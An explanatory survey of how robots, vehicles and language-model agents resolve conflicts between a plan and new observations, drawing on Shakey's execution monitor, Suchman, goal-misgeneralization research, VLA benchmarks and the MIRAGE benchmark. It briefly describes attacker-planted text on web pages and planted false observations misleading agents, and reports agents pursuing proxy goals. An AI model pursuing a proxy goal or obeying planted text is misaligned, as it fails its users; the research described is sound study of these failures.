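# How learned agents handle conflicts between a plan or checklist and new observations

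## What it means for a plan and an observation to disagree

People usually give robots, driverless vehicles and software agents a plan or instructions to follow, such as a route, script, manual or checklist. Eventually the machine observes something that doesn't match. For example, a door that the map shows as open is shut, or a booking system returns an error instead of the confirmation in the script. The machine must then decide whether the plan or the observation is wrong and what to do, often with no person nearby to ask. Engineers have worked on this problem since the early mobile robots, around 1970. It has become more pressing with systems that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody has specified for them when a plan stops applying.

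A *plan* is any course of action that a person or program fixes before execution starts. An *observation* is whatever the agent senses or reads while it acts, such as a camera image, the output of a software tool or an error message. A *plan conflict* occurs when an observation, if true, implies that a step of the plan is wrong, impossible or unsafe. For example, a dispatcher's software might compute a delivery robot's route in the morning and send it over a footbridge. If the robot arrives and its camera shows a barrier at the entrance, that observation conflicts with the planned route.

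The words "if true" matter because the conflict exists even if the barrier turns out to be a shadow. The conflict also depends on information the route leaves out, since the route lists only turns and distances. The image conflicts with the route only because crossing the bridge requires an open entrance, which the dispatcher assumed, and because the robot's position estimate places it at that bridge.

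A *learned agent* is a system that chooses actions based on training on data or reward, not only on hand-written rules. The delivery robot is one if its makers trained its steering on recordings of people driving it by remote control. A *robot policy* is a trained network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. For example, given a view of a kitchen counter and the words "put the cup on the tray", it outputs the motions of an arm. A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical paper by an author at an investment firm, gives two ordinary conflicts for such an agent: an airline cancels a flight that the agent has booked, or an API (the interface through which one program calls another) starts rejecting its requests.

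Agents meet these conflicts under *partial observability*, which means that they observe only part of the state of the world. The camera on the robot at the bridge shows the front of the barrier but not the latch or the deck behind it, and it didn't show the barrier at all until the robot turned the last corner. *Open-loop execution*, which means carrying out several planned actions without using new observations to change them, makes the problem worse. If a policy converts one image into the next two seconds of wheel commands and the barrier comes into view after half a second, the robot still carries out the remaining commands.

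### Four explanations of one barrier

The same image at the footbridge could have any of four causes, and a response that suits one can be useless or harmful for another.

Perhaps the plan was wrong from the start because the map used to make it never recorded the barrier, which has stood there for years to keep wheeled traffic off. In that case, waiting for the barrier to open is pointless. The robot needs another way across, and somebody needs to correct the map so that other robots aren't sent to the same barrier.

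The world may also have changed since the dispatcher's software computed the route. If a repair crew closed the bridge an hour ago, the robot should again take a detour, but the rest of the route is still good, and the bridge should stay on the map because the crew may finish by evening. For one robot on one errand, an outdated plan looks much like a plan that was never right, but the difference matters to whoever relies on the plan next.

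If the observation is false, for example because the "barrier" is the shadow of a railing, the robot should look again from another angle or with another sensor, and then cross. A planted observation is harder to handle. Someone might tape a printed picture of a barrier to the bridge to divert the robot, or put a false notice on a web page that a language-model agent will read. A second look through the same camera may only confirm the deception, so it helps to check a source that the deceiver does not control, such as the city's list of closures, and to warn the operator.

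Finally, the agent itself may have strayed. Suppose the robot turned one street too early and now faces the gate of a boathouse. The route is right and the gate is real, but the robot is wrong about where it is. It should work out its position and go back, because changing the map would introduce an error. In *What are plans for?*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Agre and Chapman (1988) make the general point that anyone who uses a plan has to work out which objects in the world its words refer to. With turns on a highway or cars in a parking lot, they note, this often takes effort and local knowledge.

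These explanations can also combine, as when a robot has strayed and misreads a shadow as well.

### Over-adherence and unwarranted departure

An agent can make two kinds of error. *Over-adherence* is continuing with a plan when the available evidence warranted departing from it, as when a robot has a clear image of a locked gate and drives into it. *Unwarranted departure* is leaving a plan that was right, or that the agent had no permission to leave. A robot that turns back from a shadow leaves a plan that was right, while one that correctly finds a bridge closed and cuts through a private yard departs without permission.

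The two definitions differ in whether the agent's evidence matters. Over-adherence depends on the evidence the agent had, so a robot whose camera never picked up the gate has not over-adhered. Leaving a plan that was right is an unwarranted departure even if the evidence for leaving looked good. A careful agent will therefore still make some unwarranted departures, so counting them does not by itself measure carelessness.

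Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the agent has to decide from the image, and a real gate and a convincing shadow can look nearly the same. Suppose a robot hits a gate and its makers respond by lowering the amount of evidence needed to leave the route. Their robots will hit fewer gates but turn back from more shadows. If the makers require more evidence again after complaints about late parcels, the robots will hit more gates. The right amount of evidence depends on how often such barriers are real and how much harm each mistake does, so choosing it is a probability problem.

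This trade-off applies when the quality of the evidence is fixed. A closer look or a second sensor distinguishes gates from shadows more reliably and can reduce both errors at once, though it takes more time or equipment. But better evidence does not prevent departures made without permission, such as that of the robot that was right about the bridge but entered the private yard.

Tewari also points out that even a sound change of plan can cause problems for human overseers who approved the original and for other agents that arranged their work around it. Designers also worry about agents that thrash, switching back and forth between plans. Tewari cites proposals for hysteresis guards, rules that hold an agent to its current choice until the case for switching is clear. These guards prevent some needless departures but also delay some that the evidence warrants.

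### Shakey's execution monitor

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on a mobile robot called Shakey from 1966 to 1972. A program called STRIPS planned its actions by logical deduction, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution. Programmers wrote Shakey's basic actions by hand, so it was not a learned agent in the sense used here. The "learning" in the title of the main paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), refers to storing a solved plan in general form so that the system could reuse it.

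At every step, PLANEX had to determine whether the part of the plan executed so far had produced the expected results, which part needed to come next for the task to succeed, and whether the robot could execute that part in the current state of the world. To do this with little computation, the system stored a series of *kernels* with each plan. A kernel is the set of statements that must be true for the plan to work from a given step onward.

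In one of the paper's examples, a robot in room R1 must fetch a box from room R2, so STRIPS plans two steps, going through the door and then pushing the box back through it. Leaving aside facts that never change, such as which rooms the door connects, the plan has three kernels, which PLANEX checks backwards from the goal. If the box is already in R1, the robot stops. Otherwise, if the robot and the box are both in R2, it pushes the box through the door. If instead the robot is in R1 and the box is in R2, it goes through the door. If no kernel is true, for example because the box is in a third room, STRIPS must plan again. PLANEX repeats the check from the start after each action, so the robot can skip a step that has become unnecessary or repeat one that failed, without a special rule for either.

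An earlier paper, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971), describes an anticipated scenario, rather than an actual run, that closely resembles the footbridge case. The robot must push three boxes together, but its internal model has three errors: one box is in the wrong place, another is missing, and a closed door is listed as open. The robot bumps into the box missing from its model, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box. When it can't find the misplaced box, it takes another picture and corrects the box's position. That box is already where the plan would have pushed it, so PLANEX skips that step. At the closed door, no kernel is true any longer, so STRIPS plans a route through two other doors, after which the robot resumes the original plan at its last step.

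In each of these conflicts, the observation overrides the model. The robot corrects its model to fit what it has sensed, and PLANEX tests the kernels against the corrected model. Fikes and colleagues knew that this simplified the robot's situation, since they listed inaccurate sensor data among the causes of trouble, along with failed actions and mechanical error. But the kernel check has no step that weighs a reading against the model it contradicts, so a false report of a closed door would have sent the robot on the same detour. The check also made no distinction between a door that someone had just shut and one that had never been open. Another SRI paper of the period, *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, explicitly distinguished the external world from the robot's model of it. Yet Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, still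 assumed that new information arrives already interpreted, as predicates such as "the door is closed". In the footbridge case, a good part of the doubt is about how to get from pixels to such a statement.

Fikes and colleagues admitted that many of their problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after each step instead of keeping the old one, but they rejected the idea because it would take too many resources.

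### Suchman's argument about plans

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, attacked the assumption behind such systems in *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), the thesis report that became her 1987 book of the same name. The report opens by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it, and when something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Cognitive science had used the European as its model of purposeful action. Suchman argued that all action, planned or not, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

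On this view, people use plans as resources for thinking and talking about what they are doing, but plans do not determine what people do. A plan is vague because its maker cannot foresee the circumstances, and the vagueness is useful, much as a map can omit detail because the traveller will see the terrain. Suchman (1983) had earlier argued that written office procedures remain incomplete however much detail is added. The same should hold for checklists.

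Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, argues that carrying out a plan takes abilities the plan does not specify, even when everything goes according to plan. She rejects the common reading of the argument, that plans sometimes fail and people then improvise. She called supplying these abilities a profound and unsolved problem for machines. Her verdict predates current language-model agents, which do fill in unstated steps, well or badly, so it needs testing on them.

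Agre and Chapman turned the argument into a proposal for machine design. They contrasted the plan as a program, which a simple interpreter executes step by step, with the plan as communication, which an agent interprets as a person interprets directions from a friend. A plan-as-program system can respond when a step's preconditions fail, but they doubted that this would catch enough problems. For example, putting your trousers on over your shoes may violate no precondition, but it is usually a bad idea. An agent needs a new plan whenever following the old one stops being sensible, and the executor must know about as much as the planner to judge when that happens. Their demonstration program, Pengi, played a video game without following any plan, which shows that organised behaviour is possible without one, though the game was much simpler than a real town.

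The evidence from the navigators is about people and leaves open how much of a plan a machine could safely treat as binding. Suchman's case study is more directly about machines. She filmed pairs of first-time users at a photocopier whose built-in help system matched their actions against a stored plan. The instructions were to load all the pages at once, but one pair thought the machine copied one page at a time, so they loaded only the first of three. The system could detect only that there was paper in the tray, which satisfied the step, so it made the copies. There was no plan conflict by the definition above, because nothing the system could sense contradicted its plan. One of the users then swapped in the second page and waited for the copying to start, while the machine waited for her to take the originals out.

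## Robots and vehicles that follow a learned script or a map

The photocopier in Suchman's study had no sensor that could have detected the users' mistake. Many robots and vehicles have a camera that shows the problem, but they continue with the plan anyway. A common explanation is that the plan matched the scene in nearly every example they were trained on.

Suppose engineers train the delivery robot on 10,000 simulated errands. They give it a route and a stream of camera images, and award one point for each parcel it delivers. On 50 of the errands, a barrier closes a bridge on the route. A policy that detours around barriers can score 10,000. A policy whose commands never depend on whether a barrier is in view fails on all 50, so it can score at most 9,950. The engineers could end up with either policy, because training seldom finds the best one and 50 points is small compared with what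 a robot loses in other ways, such as getting stuck on kerbs.

The same errands could also teach the robot to disregard its route. If the route nearly always follows the widest path in view, a robot that always takes the widest path will deliver almost every parcel but fail when an errand calls for a narrow alley. This robot departs from its plan without good reason, whereas one that disregards barriers follows its plan too closely. Both earn nearly full marks in training because the plan and the scene almost always agree, so the score provides very little information about which to trust when they conflict.

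### Why rare conflicts teach so little

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reasoning. In its running example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most training mazes but different behaviour in some new ones.

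A maze is called *distinguishing* if a policy can be perfect on the proxy goal and still fall short on the true goal by more than C. Distinguishing mazes make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and it lies between 0 and 1. Since training is imperfect, the only assumption about it is that it ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

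The theorem applies when α is no larger than ε. At least one of the policies that training might then produce heads for the corner in every deployment maze and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. Heading for the corner loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 in a distinguishing maze, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

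For the delivery robot, α is 50 in 10,000, or 0.005. If training allows a shortfall of 0.01, it may produce the policy that ignores barriers. If the operator then moved the robots to a district where half of all errands meet a barrier, they would fail to deliver half of the parcels.

The theorem shows only that training can end in the bad policy. Which acceptable policy a training run finds depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and a training method to arrive at some solutions before others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the model, so experiments are needed to show whether real systems end up with the bad policy.

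### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Many robot policies learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert could see at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a network more information can make it perform worse.

In one illustration, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low error in training, but the one with the full image learns to brake only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. When this network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it does not brake for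 a pedestrian in the road.

An expert's past actions leave traces in later observations, and these traces predict the expert's next action because people mostly continue what they are doing. Suppose a driver brakes once in a recording of 200 frames. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only on the two frames where braking starts and stops. It predicts about 99% of the actions correctly, but it never starts to brake when it drives the car itself.

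To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues made small changes to standard control tasks and video games. In the Atari games, for example, they added an on-screen number that encoded the previous action. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the cue. Networks with the cue needed many more demonstrations to play equally well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the cue predicted unseen demonstrations better than the other network but scored lower when it played.

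They found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, from a near-photorealistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, the network with past positions covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and collided about twice as often, though the collision figures have wide margins of error. Checking a policy against held-out recordings can therefore be misleading, since here it favoured the worse driver.

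Later papers made the same diagnosis. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused policies as having low error on recorded data but performing poorly once their own actions affect what they observe next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the case where the previous action is the misleading cue, and calls it the copycat problem. This form of causal confusion is the closest to over-adherence, because the robot has no written plan but continues what it was just doing as if following one.

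The remedies differ in what they need beyond recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network to represent every hypothesis about which parts of the observation influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ hypotheses for n parts. They then choose between hypotheses by asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagree most, or by letting the candidate policies act and comparing their rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues don't query the expert, but they need to be able to set the system's starting state. They tested their method on two simple control tasks. The copycat paper's method works from recordings alone, but only because its designers already know which cue is misleading.

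### Robot arms that reach for missing objects

Current policies for robot arms are often *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which developers build by training a network that already handles images and text to output movements. Developers commonly compare VLAs on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated household tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task for training. Success rates above 95% are now normal.

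Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores mean little, because the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by shifts in object position too small to see. They changed one thing at a time in a task that instructed the robot to pick up the salad dressing and place it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they left the bottle in place but replaced the instruction with a string such as "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the dressing.

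In effect, the arm's plan was a motion fixed in training, which did not change when the instruction or the object did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the general look of the scene triggers this motion. The policies had learned to ignore the written instruction and much of the observation, because the layout alone was enough to determine the correct action in the training scenes.

Moving the object is a fairer test than removing it. The training demonstrations show experts completing the task, so a policy that grasps at empty space may never have had an example of stopping because something was missing. It could detect the absence and still have no other learned action. When the object is only moved, a correct grasp exists and resembles the ones in training. Two of the three models tested, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. The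 newer π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units. In one suite with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials and the other two in none.

*Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. It introduces W³H-VLA, which adds depth and shape information to π0.5, and compares it with other models on LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO-Plus is another modified version of LIBERO, with seven kinds of disturbance, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a new object layout. All the models learned from the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations.

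| Model | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) | LIBERO-PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 47.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 69.4 | 45.3 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3 | 59.1 | 46.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 23.3 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | not listed | 44.8 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 53.3 |
| W³H-VLA | 98.9 | 88.2 | 62.2 |

A model's score on the ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of its score on LIBERO-PRO, which modifies those tasks. OpenVLA is by far the weakest model on the ordinary tasks but comes third on LIBERO-PRO. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, scores 20 points higher on the ordinary tasks but gets less than half of OpenVLA's score on LIBERO-PRO.

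These totals average over very different changes, which makes them look milder than the drop to zero that Zhou and colleagues reported. Some changes only rephrase the instructions or recolour objects, and a policy that replays a memorised motion passes those easily. Zhou and colleagues call this illusory robustness. A policy can therefore total near 50% and still fail almost completely when objects move.

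However, memorisation can't fully explain how these policies behave. π0.5 scores 87% on the LIBERO-Plus tests with a changed object layout. Zhang, Gao and colleagues also tested the models on a real arm, varying the blocks' positions between trials. π0.5 picked out and placed the right block in 17 of 20 trials, and W³H-VLA did so in 18. These policies do use the camera to find objects, at least within some range, though benchmarks give different results for how wide that range is.

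Part of the cause may be how designers connect the camera to the arm. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *FocusVLA* that the action network in VLA-Adapter could use either detailed image features or a small set of learned summary vectors, and came to rely more on the summaries, which were easier to use. The learned number that scaled the image features had shrunk almost to zero. They rebuilt the network so that it had to use the image features separately, and this helped more on the longest LIBERO tasks than the other changes they compared. They also note that OpenVLA-OFT doesn't pass image features directly to the part that produces movements. That could help explain its low LIBERO-PRO score, but it can't be a full explanation, because the same model does far better than OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus. FocusVLA's own LIBERO score of 98.7% comes from the ordinary suites, where a memorised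 motion also does well.

### Adapting a motion or replaying it

A robot can succeed in a new situation without noticing anything new about it. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) separated success from noticing by making objects heavier. Xu filled a simulated LIBERO milk carton, raising its weight from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and changed the instruction to "pick up the full carton of milk". For open containers such as mugs, Xu kept the original instruction and drew coffee or soup inside. Six policies attempted 23 such tasks, 20 times in each version.

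People lift heavier objects later and more slowly. Xu therefore compared the ten movement commands after each grasp in the heavy and original versions, and divided the difference by the variation between repeated runs of the same version. A ratio of 1 means the heavier object changed the motion no more than chance did. Most ratios were very close to 1.

The exceptions were no more encouraging. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction said "full", but it slowed just as much for "empty", so it was reacting to unfamiliar wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted *faster* when the container was visibly full.

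Every model succeeded less often with the heavier objects. With the written cue, most of the drop came from rewording the instruction, since the added weight lowered success by at most 8 percentage points compared with the "empty" instruction. With visible contents, π0-FAST's success rate fell from 93% to 74%. VLA-JEPA's fell by less than 10 points with either cue. Replaying a motion therefore often works, and where it does, the evidence gave the policy little reason to change it. Replaying becomes over-adherence when the usual lift fails and the policy had a cue that it would.

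For three of the six policies, Xu counted only commands that the policy issued in one batch before it could register the load. The test therefore shows whether a warning changes the planned lift, but not whether these policies adjust after they sense the weight.

One reason for the result is that LIBERO assigns every object the same density, so during training weight depended only on size, and a full mug never weighed more than an empty one. Xu could predict an object's mass from the networks' internal activity better than chance, though less reliably than its category, so the activity contained some information about mass that the motion didn't use. Xu thinks this is probably because the demonstrations mainly record whether the task succeeded. If one way of lifting works for almost every object, nothing in the data rewards learning a second way.

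### The agent that kept following its partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the agent received its own penalties as an input. This makes it harder to argue that the agent failed to perceive the relevant fact, which is a possible explanation in all the cases above.

The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and sometimes vanished partway through. Although it received no reward specifically for following, the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order, so its first attempt was usually correct.

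Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it throughout, despite repeated penalties. A sensible agent would have started exploring for itself after the first penalty or two. The agent did far worse than one that moved at random, which would have scored near zero.

In training, the partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to use penalties to detect a wrong partner. Its training fit two goals equally well, visiting the spheres in the correct order and following the partner. Shah and colleagues call such cases *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. They contrast this with cases where the skills themselves fail. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost much less reward than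 when it skilfully followed a bad partner.

In two of their other examples, a system repeated a learned behavior when it no longer served a purpose. In a grid game, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. One agent was trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields, at the expense of apples. The second example used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating an expression after first asking the user for two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

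Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to display the problem, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The partner-following agent is better evidence because it came from other researchers' work and was not designed to fail.

More varied training helped where Shah and colleagues tried it. A grid-game agent trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The partner-following agent's original developers had proposed training it with a wider range of good and bad partners. Shah and colleagues repeat the proposal but don't report testing it on that agent. It is hard to anticipate which features of training need to vary, because so many stay fixed without anyone noticing.

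Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, later tried to get around this difficulty by letting an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. They used CoinRun, a video game in which agents are known to learn a goal that matches fetching the coin only during training. Help consistently improved the results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent has no internal sign of a conflict to act on, because training gave it no reason to track the coin.

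Abdel Sadek and colleagues change the training distribution. They measure a policy's *regret* in a situation, which is the gap between its return and the best return possible there. Standard training samples situations from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return. They instead have an adversary choose the situations with the greatest regret, and train the policy to keep that regret small. If the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the mouse's route depends on the cheese's position.

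They prove that any policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best return in deployment, however common the distinguishing mazes are there. The guarantee assumes that the policy can see the whole maze. If the agent sees only part of it, the guarantee weakens by the regret that even the best single policy cannot avoid. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary can construct the distinguishing situations and that the reward is reliable in them, so a simulator for the delivery robot would have to close bridges and score detours correctly. In their grid-world experiments, standard training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced ones less often still, though these results fall short of the full guarantee.

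### Vehicles with outdated maps

The same problem arises with a vehicle's map, and engineers can measure it by removing parts of the map and observing how the output changes. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that draws a detailed map of the road around a car, with lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The network uses the car's cameras and a coarse navigation map from OpenStreetMap, which supplies only the lines of the roads.

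The network starts from random lines and refines them in several steps. Each layer uses the navigation map first and then the camera features. Monninger and colleagues compare this to updating a prior belief with evidence. When the map has a road that the cameras don't show, the network should drop the road if it no longer exists, but keep it if a truck is blocking the view.

The drawn lines are scored by mean average precision, which rises when the network draws more of the true lines in the right places and fewer false ones. Over an area of 100 by 50 metres, the network scored 27.2% with the map, while a comparable network without one scored 22.4%. In a separate comparison, the map did not improve the score at a range of 60 metres, where the cameras see well, but raised it by more than half at 120 and 150 metres. Relying on the map far ahead is therefore reasonable, but errors in the map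 are also hardest to detect there.

Monninger and colleagues report that the network can rely too much on the map and leave out roads that the sensors detect but the map lacks. The scene they show is weaker evidence than their description suggests, because it is a badly lit night view in which a side road is barely visible, and the network without a map missed the road too.

The systematic tests are more convincing. Deleting road lines from the navigation map at random lowered the score steadily, and with more than 70% of the lines gone it fell below the score with no map. The network would then have done better to ignore the map, but it had learned from maps that were nearly always right. A real map seldom lacks 70% of its roads, so the threshold matters little in practice. However, a single missing road at a junction could matter a good deal to a car there, and an average over many scenes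 would hardly show the effect.

A wrong map lowered the score more than a missing one. With a map cut from a random spot in the area, perhaps not near a road, the score fell from 26.6% to 20.1%. With a map from another place where a car had driven, it fell to 17.8%, so a believable map of the wrong street misled the network more than an odd one. The robot at the boathouse gate had a similar problem, because its route was correct for a different place.

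The remedy resembles the varied training in the partner example. Monninger and colleagues removed some map lines during training too, so that the training included scenes in which the cameras showed a road and the map didn't. Removing 10% gave the best results across the whole range of map damage. Removing 20% worked better than 30% when the map was complete, but 30% made the network steadier when much of the map was missing. To keep the network from relying too much on the cameras, they also blanked out the camera features in 30% of training cases, which raised the score from 26.6% to 27.2%.

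When 10% of the training cases used a map from another driving location, the model scored 24.0% with a wrong map, only slightly below its 24.7% with a correct one. Without those wrong maps in training, it scored 26.6% with correct maps. As a rough illustration, if the average score changes linearly with the share of wrong maps, training with wrong maps improves the average only once nearly a quarter of the maps in use are wrong. A fleet with good positioning would therefore do better on average without this training, unless the rare failures are much more harmful than the average suggests. The scores are for drawn lines, and no car used those lines to drive.

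### Letting a vehicle correct its map

Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, ran a related system on real roads on the campus of the University of California, San Diego. They equipped a modified golf cart with two front cameras, a laser scanner and a network that draws lane and road lines as the cart moves. They aimed to find places where an existing map no longer matches the campus.

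The system divides the ground into half-metre squares and counts how often the network draws a line through each one. It keeps only lines that recur in enough frames, which should filter out passing shadows. It then compares these lines with the old map in blocks of 30 by 30 metres and flags every block where the agreement falls below a threshold. A person lays the new lines over the old map, resolves the conflicts and decides what to change.

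This arrangement lets the observation overrule the map, as PLANEX also did, and adds a check on the observation that PLANEX lacked. Counting over many frames removes occasional errors but strengthens an error that the network makes every time. How often that happens depends on training. A network trained only on a public driving dataset scored 13.0% on the campus, and at that level most disagreements with the map would probably be the network's mistakes. After further training on campus scenes, it scored 56.9%. Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues drew the training and test scenes at random from the same four areas, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with those roads.

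The cart also went into an area used for neither training nor testing, where construction had changed a junction. Temporary white barriers had narrowed one of the roads, and the new map showed the narrower road, but an older satellite image did not. On the other side of the junction, orange traffic posts blocked part of the view and the network drew a confused outline. A low agreement score would flag both places, and the person reviewing them would have to work out that one is a changed road and the other a bad view.

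The procedure is also slow by design. It improves the map for later trips, so a cart that meets a new barrier on its current trip still needs another mechanism to react within a fraction of a second.

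## Language-model agents given a flawed plan or manual

The golf cart's software could compare the old map with the new lines because they were separate sets of data. Language-model agents usually lack such a comparison because their plans and observations are both text in the model's *context*, which is everything the model reads before producing its next piece of output.

Many of these agents run in a loop called ReAct. The model reads its context, writes a sentence or two of reasoning and names an action, such as clicking a link or opening a file. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. PLANEX tested its kernels after every action, but no part of this loop tests whether the plan still applies. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the plan is therefore only advisory. The model chooses each action based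 on the whole context, and its choice may not match the plan.

An agent can drift away from a good plan for two reasons. A long task fills the context with error messages, file contents and the model's own earlier reasoning, and language models often make poor use of text from much further back. Training on similar tasks also gives a model its own way of doing them, which may differ from the plan. An agent can also keep to a bad plan, because an explicit instruction may influence it more than a line of output that contradicts the instruction. Text that an attacker has planted on a web page enters the context in the same way as a genuine observation.

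### Guides with four kinds of flaw

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that measures how agents cope with bad guidance. The agent gets a clear goal and a guide to reaching it. The experimenters then damage the guide, or change the environment so that the guide no longer fits. The goal never changes, and every task stays solvable.

An *incomplete* guide omits a step, such as uploading a photo when reviewing an order. An *incorrect* guide contains something false, such as a weapon recipe that lists the wrong components. An *underspecified* guide is too vague, such as one that reduces a shopping list to "get the necessary ingredients". A *misaligned* guide was right when it was written, but the environment has since changed, such as when roadworks block a street on the route.

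These names describe how the experimenters made each flaw, and the agent can't always tell the types apart. Nearly all the flaws match two of the four explanations of the barrier, that the plan was wrong from the start or that the world has changed. False observations are rare in MIRAGE, so an agent that always believed what it observed would seldom be misled, and the benchmark mainly tests for over-adherence to the plan.

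Three of the four settings are simulated worlds. In the first, the agent walks through a village on a 12-by-12 grid and sees only the squares next to it. In the second, it collects ingredients from a farm, a shop and several harbours and cooks a dish. In the third, a dungeon game, it must craft a suitable weapon and defeat a boss. Fu and colleagues tested five models in these worlds, with 100 tasks for each kind of guide. Five people also attempted a sample of the tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent for agents using the ReAct loop. Fu and colleagues left out cooking without a guide because the recipe defines the dish.

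| Task and guide | People | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen-3-235B | Qwen-3-14B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, perfect | 96 | 85 | 58 | 58 | 63 | 38 |
| Navigation, incorrect | 72 | 72 | 31 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Navigation, misaligned | 78 | 65 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 15 |
| Navigation, none | 44 | 30 | 32 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Cooking, perfect | 89 | 98 | 93 | 88 | 68 | 78 |
| Cooking, misaligned | 100 | 91 | 72 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
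| Game, perfect | 61 | 70 | 69 | 45 | 46 | 44 |
| Game, incorrect | 44 | 12 | 26 | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| Game, misaligned | 78 | 42 | 42 | 28 | 15 | 22 |
| Game, none | 33 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

In the paper's appendix, GPT-4o-mini does about as well at navigation with an incorrect route guide as with none. It succeeds in 38% of tasks when the guide has wrong distances and 23% when it has wrong turns, an average of about 30%, compared with 32% without a guide. The paper's table instead lists 19% for incorrect guides, which would suggest that a wrong route can be worse than no route. For the other four models, the appendix averages match the table.

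For most of the other models, a flawed guide was better than no guide. GPT-4.1-mini reached its destination 72% of the time with an incorrect guide and 30% of the time without one. This makes sense because the guide's distances and turn counts were off by only one, and it also described landmarks that the agent could use to check its position. An agent that discarded the guide at the first error would have done worse.

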